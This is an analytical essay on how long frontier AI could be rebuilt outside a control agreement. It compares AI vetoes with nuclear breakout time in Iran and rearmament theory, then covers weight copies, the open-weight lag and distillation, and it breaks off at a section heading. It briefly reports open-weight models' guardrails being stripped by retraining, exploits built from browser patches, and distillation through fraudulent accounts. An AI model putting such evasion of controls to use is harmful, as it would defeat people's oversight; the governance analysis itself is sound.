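# Reconstitution time: how fast frontier AI could be rebuilt outside an agreement, and whether a veto binds

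## What an AI veto is, and when it binds

An AI veto is a recognised power to stop a training run, a release or a whole line of AI development. There is a clear example in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first two members. The council can act only if its members all agree. A technical body tracks chips and proposes limits, and either council member can overrule it. The technical body's director may change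 certain limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The power extends to individual training runs. The treaty measures a run's size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that much. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both in the building, and either can refuse.

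Requiring unanimity can block restrictions on AI as well as training runs, though. An inspector who withholds a signature stops a training run, but a council member who lets an emergency tightening lapse on day thirty allows more AI development. Evasion is a worry only after the inspector's refusal, because whoever wanted the run may still want it.

Other bodies can hold a veto too. A company's board can refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. A government can act by order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, after what a quoted official called recklessness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days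 that month, according to Rasser (2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). In September, Senate negotiators were reported to want to give the government a statutory power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A month later, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) described an unpublished White House framework as a licensing system in all but name.

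Partners in a joint AI project could also share a veto if each held some of the keys to the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project of nine founding states, led by the United States, that would encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part of it. Unlocking it would require two thirds of the founders to agree, so any four could keep it locked.

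A refusal by any of these bodies means the party isn't allowed to go ahead, but it might still be able to do so elsewhere, with its own chips and people. A veto is binding if it still stops the activity when the party tries to get around it. Whether a veto binds may depend mainly on how long getting around it would take.

### What it takes to remake a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, consists mostly of an enormous list of numbers called weights. In a training run, a program shows the model vast amounts of data, repeatedly measuring how far off its outputs are and adjusting the weights slightly. Pre-training does this on large general datasets. Post-training then adapts the result, for instance to follow instructions or write software. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on suitable chips, which is called inference.

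The cost of inference grows with the number of users, while training is a single huge expense that doesn't depend on how many people later use the model (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the paper that makes this distinction, projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A party that loses access to its model therefore needs enough chips to run it if it has a copy of the weights, but otherwise has to train a model again, which takes months as well as money.

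Remaking a model draws on four things: weights, compute, code and staff know-how. Compute means the chips, power and data centres used to train and run models. Code is the software that prepares the data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and runs the training. Know-how is what the staff who built the original model remember but never wrote down, such as which settings made a training run fail.

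Abecassis and colleagues have a shorter list of core inputs (compute, talent and data) because they ask a different question. They ask what middle-sized countries would need to build a first frontier model of their own, whereas a vetoed party has often built one already, so there may be finished weights and working code to take. Data matters in both cases, but most of it is public, as they note. The expensive part is the labels and annotations that experts are paid to produce. These are stored in the developer's files next to the code, so a team that takes either will probably try to take both.

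### Reconstitution time, and what it is not

Reconstitution time (R) is the time a party needs to regain a named capability outside the control arrangement, counted from its decision to try. The capability has to be named because getting last year's model running for fifty engineers is a far smaller job than training next year's. R also depends on the party, since the same veto might leave a start-up unable to rebuild but delay a large state by only a few weeks.

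Breakout time is the special case in which the party starts from what an agreement permits and aims at what it forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the starting point depends heavily on how the agreement is drafted. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters unmonitored if their computing capacity was no more than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at its theoretical peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A large data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, whose owner had just expelled the inspectors, would take about three hours at peak speed. Breakout time therefore depends heavily on how much hardware a treaty leaves in place, though crossing the legal limit is still a long way from having a superintelligence.

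Scher and colleagues concede that existing chips may make the breakout time too short for others to intervene. They write that breakout might take a country a decade or more if the world scrapped its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They would still keep the chips, partly so that people can continue using today's models, and rely on verification and political will.

R is easy to confuse with the legal right to leave. MIRI's *Summary* describes a withdrawal clause with 12 months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members have time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building. A notice period sets the date on which a state is free of its promise. It does not directly affect what the state can build by then, but it can do so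 indirectly. Under MIRI's clause, the other members may use the 12 months to make sure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state has to cooperate. If that worked, the state would leave with a much longer R than it had when it gave notice.

The raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now, is a different quantity again. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. It is tempting to read this as the time China would need to draw level if the United States stopped, but that is catch-up time, and it can be a good deal longer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers in which the follower is six months behind and yet needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted. Much of the follower's speed comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and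 results from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. (Both numbers are assumptions borrowed from a published scenario. Nobody has measured them.)

Catch-up time equals R only when the vetoed party is the follower and its target is the point where the leader stopped. A vetoed leader, by contrast, is trying to return to a point it has already reached. It might do so within weeks if it kept the weights, or take longer than its rival if it lost its chips.

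An off switch is no substitute for a binding veto either. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, argues that "stopping is an institutional architecture, not merely a technical artifact," and finds that existing rules often impose a duty to stop without securing the control needed to do it. Even a perfect switch halts only the machines it is wired to, and taking a model away from customers leaves its weights on the developer's disks. Forethought's plan partly addresses this by combining kill switches in the project's data centres with the divided weights, so that a government that seized the buildings would not automatically have a usable model.

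The more ambitious proposals build the switch into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes processors that enforce agreed rules on what they may compute, and accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of all or most member states. No state could suddenly abandon such a deal. A state that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by going back to producing ordinary ones, but Aarne and Petrie add that "this would give others a chance to react". The strength of the control therefore still depends on whether other states can react before the departing state rebuilds.

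### The test

Two delays count against the veto holder. The detection delay, D, runs from the start of a violation until others know of it with enough confidence to act. The response delay, ℓ, runs from that moment until a countermeasure has taken effect, and it includes the time that governments or directors spend making up their minds. A veto binds a party only if

R > D + ℓ

The comparison is adapted from Gan, who considers a leader that pauses and a follower that secretly continues. The leader is exposed until it has detected the follower's advance and put its response in place, or until the agreed pause ends, whichever comes first. This exposure must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time. A veto with no end date removes the expiry term, and replacing catch-up time with reconstitution time then gives the inequality above. (Gan uses R for the remaining months of the pause, so Gan's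 symbols do not match those used here.) Gan's leader responds by restarting its own programme, but a veto holder has more options and might instead cut off the power, seize the chips or impose sanctions.

Suppose a company has lost a vote in a joint project and would need nine months to rebuild the disputed model abroad. Its partners would need four months to find out and three more to shut the new site down. Then R is 9, D + ℓ is 7, and the veto binds with two months to spare. Now suppose an engineer left with a copy of the weights, which cuts R to one month. The veto no longer binds, even though the project's charter and the partners' vigilance are unchanged. The company would have its model back three months before anyone noticed, so even an instant response would be too late. For the veto to bind again, the partners would have to detect the rebuild and shut it down in less than a month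 in total.

R is counted from the decision to rebuild and D from the first violation, so comparing them directly assumes that both happen on the same day. They may not, because a careful party will do whatever it lawfully can before it breaks a rule. If the company in the example spends its first three months legally leasing a building and hiring staff, only six months of work remain when the violation begins. Those six months are the response window, the time others have to detect and respond to a violation before it succeeds. Detection and response still take seven months, so a veto that seemed to have a two-month margin is now a month too slow.

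The argument that rebuild time limits a veto's strength has four premises, and later sections test each one.

1. The vetoed party wants to go on. Somebody who has come to agree with the refusal will not look for a way round it, however short the way is.
2. The party can rebuild the capability somewhere the veto holder does not control.
3. Others can stop it only before it finishes. Once the capability exists, they can no longer undo it, or not at a price they would pay.
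4. They would act in time if they could. Gan makes this a condition on the payoffs: a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and the added risk of catastrophe.

If the first three premises hold, a rebuild that takes less time than D + ℓ defeats the veto. Showing that the veto holds against a slower rebuild also requires the fourth premise, because a party that needs nine months will still succeed if the governments that detect it in month four decide that stopping it is not worth a confrontation.

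## Breakout and rearmament time in nuclear arms control

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known case of governments choosing a breakout time and then working out how much equipment and material the country could keep. Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama had told his negotiators that, for ten years, Iran should need at least a year to produce the nuclear material for one bomb, according to an official in a White House briefing included in the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*.

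Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to give other countries enough time to respond. The figure was also useful in domestic politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who found it "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically".

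### How a year became a limit on centrifuges

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written shortly before the deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the quantities for Iran. Turning natural uranium into one bomb's worth, about 27 kg of weapons-grade material, takes roughly 5,000 SWU. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Hence

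breakout time in years ≈ 5,000 ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Breakout time is how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran was running 9,000 centrifuges. At 1 SWU per centrifuge per year, they would have needed six to seven months. Switching on another 9,000 idle centrifuges would have cut that to about three months. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges, which would need almost exactly one year at the same rate.

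That calculation assumes Iran starts from natural uranium, but Iran had a large stock that was already partly enriched, and most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20% has only four, and producing it takes about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Even Iran's stock of 3.5% material would have cut the six to seven months to three.

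The negotiators therefore limited the stock as well. Iran had to reduce about 10,000 kg of enriched uranium to 300 kg and, for 15 years, enrich no further than 3.67%. If those 300 kg are uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, they contain some 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. Heinonen calculated that 500 kg would cut the breakout time of 6,500 centrifuges from nine months to between seven and eight. By similar arithmetic, the permitted 300 kg would still take perhaps a month off Iran's one-year breakout time, so the official figure was probably based on IR-1s running slightly below 1 SWU, as they often had.

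When the limits took effect in January 2016, the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* announced that breakout time had risen from two or three months to 12 or more.

Critics disputed the inputs to the breakout estimate. Alan Kuperman, of the University of Texas, thought it "laughable" to count only the 5,060 working centrifuges when Iran could keep roughly 14,000 more as spares. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replies that stored centrifuges would take a long time to bring into use. Iran had installed about 6,000 in its best year, so another 13,000 would take more than two years at that rate, and inspectors would almost certainly notice. The paper also argues that destroying the spares would not have been safer, because Iran would have demanded a factory to replace broken machines, and a legal factory would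 have made a secret enrichment programme harder to detect.

### What the figure left out

Breakout time covered only producing the material. Iran would also have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core and build a device to detonate it. American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that these steps would also take about a year, but Iran could do them while the centrifuges were running, so the estimate for a finished bomb was still about a year.

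More seriously, the one-year figure left out secret sites. It assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use hidden ones. To address that risk, the negotiators arranged for inspectors to track uranium from the ore onwards and monitor centrifuge workshops, so a secret plant would need its own secret supply chain. Such monitoring can make a hidden programme less likely, but it doesn't show how many months breakout at a secret site would take. Heinonen lists past surprises, including a Soviet centrifuge programme that went undetected for years and a Syrian reactor that came "a bit out of the blue".

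Heinonen argued that a breakout time should be judged against the time needed to detect a violation plus the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance, which is essentially D + ℓ. He thought inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. A concealed one would take longer to detect, because laboratories would need at least two months to analyse samples from the plants, and a second set of samples and Iran's explanations would take another month. After that delay, the breakout times he had calculated for the draft deal would leave three or four months to act, while a full year's breakout time would leave about nine.

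The figure did not measure whether Iran wanted a bomb. The Arms Control Association also doubted that a state would risk a war for one untested weapon. Building several would take longer and give others more chances to notice. The association warned in 2020 that the end of the breakout period might be treated as a deadline and used to justify a military strike, which would only delay Iran and might persuade it to build a bomb.

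### From a year to a week, and then to uncertainty

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, notifying the inspectors as it went. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian breakout estimates and enriched uranium stocks*, put breakout time at 3.8 months by February 2020. In April 2021 Iran started enriching to 60%, which leaves only two atoms of other uranium isotopes for every three of uranium-235. A State Department official estimated in March 2022 that breakout might take as little as a week, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought it would "probably" take less than a week.

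Returning to the deal's limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, but it would still have known how to run better ones. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* singles out the experience Iran gained with 60% enrichment and advanced centrifuges.

The time Iran needed to produce a finished weapon fell much less. In April 2022 the State Department still thought that building the device would take about a year, so on its estimates Iran was roughly as far from a bomb as in 2015, even though breakout time had shrunk from a year to a week. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a shorter estimate in 2023, telling Congress that it would take several months. The main effect of the shorter breakout time was to reduce warning, because Iran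 could now finish in a week the stage that inspectors could see best, and the remaining stage was easier to hide.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and official estimates of the setback ranged from months to many years. Just Security reported a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that put it at months. CIA Director John Ratcliffe told lawmakers that Iran would need "years" to overcome the damage, especially to its only known plant for making uranium metal, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists an Israeli estimate of "many years", a Pentagon estimate of one to two years, and the view of Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that Iran could resume enrichment within months.

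Ratcliffe was estimating how long it would take to recover from the destruction, while Grossi was estimating how long it would take to get some centrifuges running again. In FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump’s Claims on Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association expected a full rebuild of the plants to take years, but thought a small number of centrifuges at an undisclosed site could produce weapons-grade uranium in months.

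The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* gave a more comparable pair of figures in May 2026. Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, so the bombing had added about six months. Two months of further war, starting in February 2026, had not changed the estimate, partly because the new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets and partly because Iran was thought to still have its uranium.

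The strikes also ended most inspections. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA could not verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should check monthly under its guidelines. That uranium is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

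A draft memorandum in June 2026 called on Iran at least to dilute its uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November, Iran's nuclear programme was still in dispute and Iran still refused to send any of the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

The strikes therefore lengthened R by about six months, but they may well have lengthened D too, because detection now depends mainly on foreign intelligence. US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but no inspector can confirm this. It is hard to say whether the others' margin grew or shrank.

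### Can a short rebuild time deter cheating?

The Iran deal was meant to slow one country's rebuilding. Older theory starts from a world in which all the great powers have disarmed and any of them could rearm. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin discussed this problem in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and Schelling developed it in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962). Disarmament removes weapons but leaves the knowledge and industry to make them, so a serious crisis could set off a race to rearm. Schelling's example was the United States, which in 1939 had almost none of the munitions it would later use in the Second World War. Its lack of arms delayed its entry into the war but did not prevent it.

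Schelling concluded that deterrence would survive disarmament, because a government thinking of cheating would have to expect its rivals to rearm too. Cheating would then gain little, unless a small head start was enough to win the race, in which case every government would be afraid of starting second. He therefore wanted disarmament planners to consider how fast each side could rearm and how well its ability to rearm would survive an attack.

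In *The Abolition* (1984), the American journalist Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up their nuclear weapons but openly keep the ability to rebuild them within a short, agreed time. They could also keep defences against a small hidden arsenal. Deterrence would then depend on factories and blueprints. Michael Mazarr's "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals" (1995) made a less drastic proposal, in which states would ban assembled, ready-to-use weapons and store the parts separately under monitoring, so that they could reassemble an arsenal if anyone cheated.

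A short R is the usual worry about breakout, as in the Iranian case, where others must act before the bomb exists. Schell and Mazarr instead treat a short R as a safeguard, because it lets others respond soon after a cheat has built bombs. A cheat who has the only bombs for a few weeks may not be able to do much with them.

If two disarmed rivals can rebuild their nuclear weapons equally fast and one starts secretly, its monopoly lasts as long as the other takes to find out and decide to follow. Suppose each needs eight weeks to rebuild, and the rival takes three weeks to find out and one week to decide. The cheat has its bombs in week 8 and the rival has its own in week 12, a gap of four weeks. If both could rebuild in two weeks, the cheat would finish in week 2, before the rival had noticed, and the rival would finish in week 6, so the gap would still be four weeks.

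When both sides can rebuild equally fast, the cheat's lead is the time its rival needs to detect the cheating and decide what to do, so a shorter rebuild time for everyone does not by itself shorten the lead. The lead shrinks if secrecy slows the cheat down. In the first version of the example, a cheat that needed 11 weeks because it had to hide its work would be only one week ahead. Otherwise, deterrence depends on the rival's workshops surviving the four-week lead. The first few bombs cannot prevent retaliation if the workshops are numerous and well protected, but a handful of known sites would be a tempting target.

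The main objection to these schemes is the temptation to strike first, which Schelling himself later raised. In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), he imagined a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice and to hit each other's nuclear facilities, which they had already targeted. Whoever got the first few weapons could coerce or attack the rest. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote. Shorter rebuild times would make it more nervous, because a government that suspected a rival of rebuilding would have only days to check before it had to start rebuilding too, and a false alarm could set off the race everyone wanted to avoid.

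### Where the analogy with AI fails

Part of the Iranian calculation applies quite well to AI. The estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach MIRI's legal limit comes from dividing the total work required by the rate at which the machines do it, as does the one-year figure for Iran's centrifuges. The theory of rearmament also has a counterpart in AI, since the leader in Gan's account deters cheating during a pause by being ready to restart its own programme.

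But the deterrent works only if a late response is still worth something. A country that rebuilds its bomb four weeks after its rival can still retaliate with it. An AI developer that restarts four weeks late may fall further behind, because models write code and run experiments that help build their successors, so the side with the better model may also improve faster. Enriched uranium has no such effect, because the first 10 kg doesn't speed up the centrifuges that make the next 10. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic" for a related reason. Some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other, and a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. No one knows how large an AI lead would have to be to become permanent, and if small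 leads fade, Schelling's kind of stability might still be possible.

Model weights pose a different problem because they can be copied. Iran no longer had the 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium it shipped abroad under the deal, but a government that handed over a model's weights could keep an identical file. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and compare it with the records. They can't do this with model weights, and deleting every known copy does not prove that there isn't another.

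Agreeing on what counts as breakout is also much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. One bomb's worth of uranium was a fairly clear threshold, although Kuperman argued that a bomb might need less and others doubted that a single bomb would be much use. For AI, the threshold might be a model that can help design a deadly virus, one that can carry out AI research without people, or superintelligence. The same country, with the same chips, could be weeks from one of these and years from another. Laboratories can measure how far a sample of uranium is from weapons grade, but there is no comparable way to measure how far a model is from superintelligence. Two governments could therefore agree on a breakout time of one year and still disagree about whether they had achieved it.

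## Model weights: what a copy saves

Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. They would also just fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the model took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Those chips would need more than 11 years to repeat that computation, even at peak speed, but someone with a copy of the weights could probably have the model running on them within days.

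Few parties would try to rebuild a model on 16 chips. With 100,000 H100s, the computation would take less than a day at peak speed, so a copy saves a party with a large data centre little computing time. It does save the work around the final training run, such as preparing the data, testing settings in smaller runs, recovering from failures and post-training. That work can take many months, and a party that only wants the old model back can skip all of it. R is then only the time needed to find enough chips to run the model. This is why R fell from nine months to one in the earlier example, when an engineer left with the weights.

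### What the holder can do, and what is still missing

Someone with a copy can use the model at once, without an account or usage limits, and without the developer seeing how they use it. Models that anyone can download give some idea of what this access allows. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

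The holder can also change the model. Relatively little further training can adapt it to a new task or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions the removal of guardrails as the main drawback of open weights. A company that sells access to a model can close the account of a customer who misuses it, but it cannot cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

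A copy is useful for research too. The holder can study the model's internal calculations, use it to write code, or have it produce training data for another model.

Sixteen chips might be enough to run the model for a small team, but a public product with millions of users needs data centres. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that wants its revenue back would recover very little by running the model for only fifty engineers, but a state that wants help with cyberattacks might not need much more than that. AI research falls somewhere in between, since one copy is useful to a laboratory but thousands working in parallel would be far more useful.

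A copy doesn't contain instructions for making the next model either. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which people can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code needed to replicate the model. Developers rarely release the data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Many people therefore have copies of models they couldn't remake. They can continue training where the developer stopped, but building a new generation often means training from scratch.

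Thieves also miss out on what the developer learns from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. A stolen copy doesn't include that feedback, so it stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it.

Model weights have leaked before, though as far as is publicly known, never those of a model that led the field at the time. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither company could retrieve the leaked copies. Both developers had given copies to outsiders, so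 the leaks did not require anyone to break into the developers' own computers.

### Why deletion has a floor

If every company with a closed model deleted its weights and no hidden copies survived, each could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, on the same day. Deletion would therefore set them back only to roughly that model's level. Locking the weights away would set them back no further, even if the storage were perfectly secure.

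This also limits which capabilities a veto can cover. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do something, R for that capability is the time needed to download its weights and find chips. A veto on it will not bind unless the chips are very hard to get, or others can detect and stop the attempt within days.

The minimum AI capability available outside an agreement can rise but is unlikely to fall, because nobody can delete every copy of a model's weights once they have spread. Closing the large data centres wouldn't remove that capability either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance with a lag of a year or less.

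Rebuild time, though, depends on more than the distance between the floor and the frontier. A developer that had lost only its weights would still have its code, staff, chips and records of what worked, so it might get back to its old level faster than it first reached it. A newcomer with the same download but none of those advantages could take far longer, or fail. Deletion might therefore delay the leading companies by a few months but stop a group that could have reached the frontier only by stealing a copy.

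### How far behind the open models are

The latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

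Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

The lag on release day understates how far open models trail closed ones, because it leaves out the wait for the next open model. Epoch AI includes this wait by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it recalculated the models' scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model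 as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Raschka's rule is closer to the strict version, so his figure of about three months may mean that the gap narrowed during 2026. It may also reflect a different mix of tests, or the timing of his measurement, which he took on a single day shortly after a strong release.

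A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in ability. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, and open models were 4.4 months behind. Hence

closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, its open rival can handle one of about seven hours. That difference matters, but not to a team that only needs a model for six-hour tasks.

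Open models tend to be further behind closed ones on hacking than on general indexes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched one released seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it appeared, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's October paper, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If a veto is mainly about cyberattacks, the floor set by open models is lower than the general indexes suggest.

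Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too small. First, open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Second, leading companies don't always release their best models. The second reason matters a good deal here because a veto over a company applies to all the models it has, including unreleased ones. If the company had an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one and the measured lag were three months, the real lag would be about seven months.

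The figures may also be too large. A benchmark usually tests a model with standard settings, while a determined user can give it better tools and more time. Developers of open models may also withhold some models. Alibaba, for instance, has offered customers access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. The open-weight lag measures the capability available to everyone, and a particular company or government may have much more.

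These lags also limit the value of theft. While the frontier keeps moving, a thief who steals the best model gains only a few months over people who wait for an equally good free one. A freeze might make the copy more valuable, because open developers would stop catching up, or at least slow down. How much they would slow down depends partly on how much they have been learning from the leaders' models.

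### Learning from a model without its weights

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The follower still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it can do without many of the examples it would otherwise have to pay experts to write, and it doesn't have to discover by trial and error which lines of reasoning work.

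Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but disputes arise when they distil another developer's. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses.

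ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, and that one Alibaba campaign had involved 151 million exchanges. Anthropic may have already counted some of those exchanges in June. Most of this activity targeted models below the company's best. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one case of illicit distillation involving a model from its top Fable or Mythos classes.

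The US government has made a stronger claim. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. The agencies also think it significantly shortens development times.

The agencies give the example of Moonshot, which they say used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out on about 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot gathered the data, trained on it and released the model in less than eight weeks.

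The advisory's details call for some caution, however. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, according to Epoch AI's records, came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The accusations could still be true, but these problems make it hard to work out how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

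That share matters a lot for a follower whose access is cut off. It would keep the answers it had already collected and the models it had trained on them, so it would not fall back, but it would need more experiments and expert data to advance on its own. If distillation is the core of its strategy, a measured lag of three months is a poor guide to how long it would need without access, which could be several times as long. If distillation is only a supplement, cutting it off might add a few weeks. In either case, ideas would still spread through published research and departing staff.

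Cutting off access is also difficult while the model is on sale. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they come from. A veto on new training runs would leave existing models on sale, and a follower could keep distilling them until it had nearly caught up to where the leader stopped. Withdrawing the models would stop new distillation sooner, but the public would also lose access to them.

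Stolen weights make distillation easier still. The thief has no accounts that can be banned and can ask the model as many questions as its chips allow. It can also record the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which is more informative for training than the finished text.

### How a frozen model can keep improving

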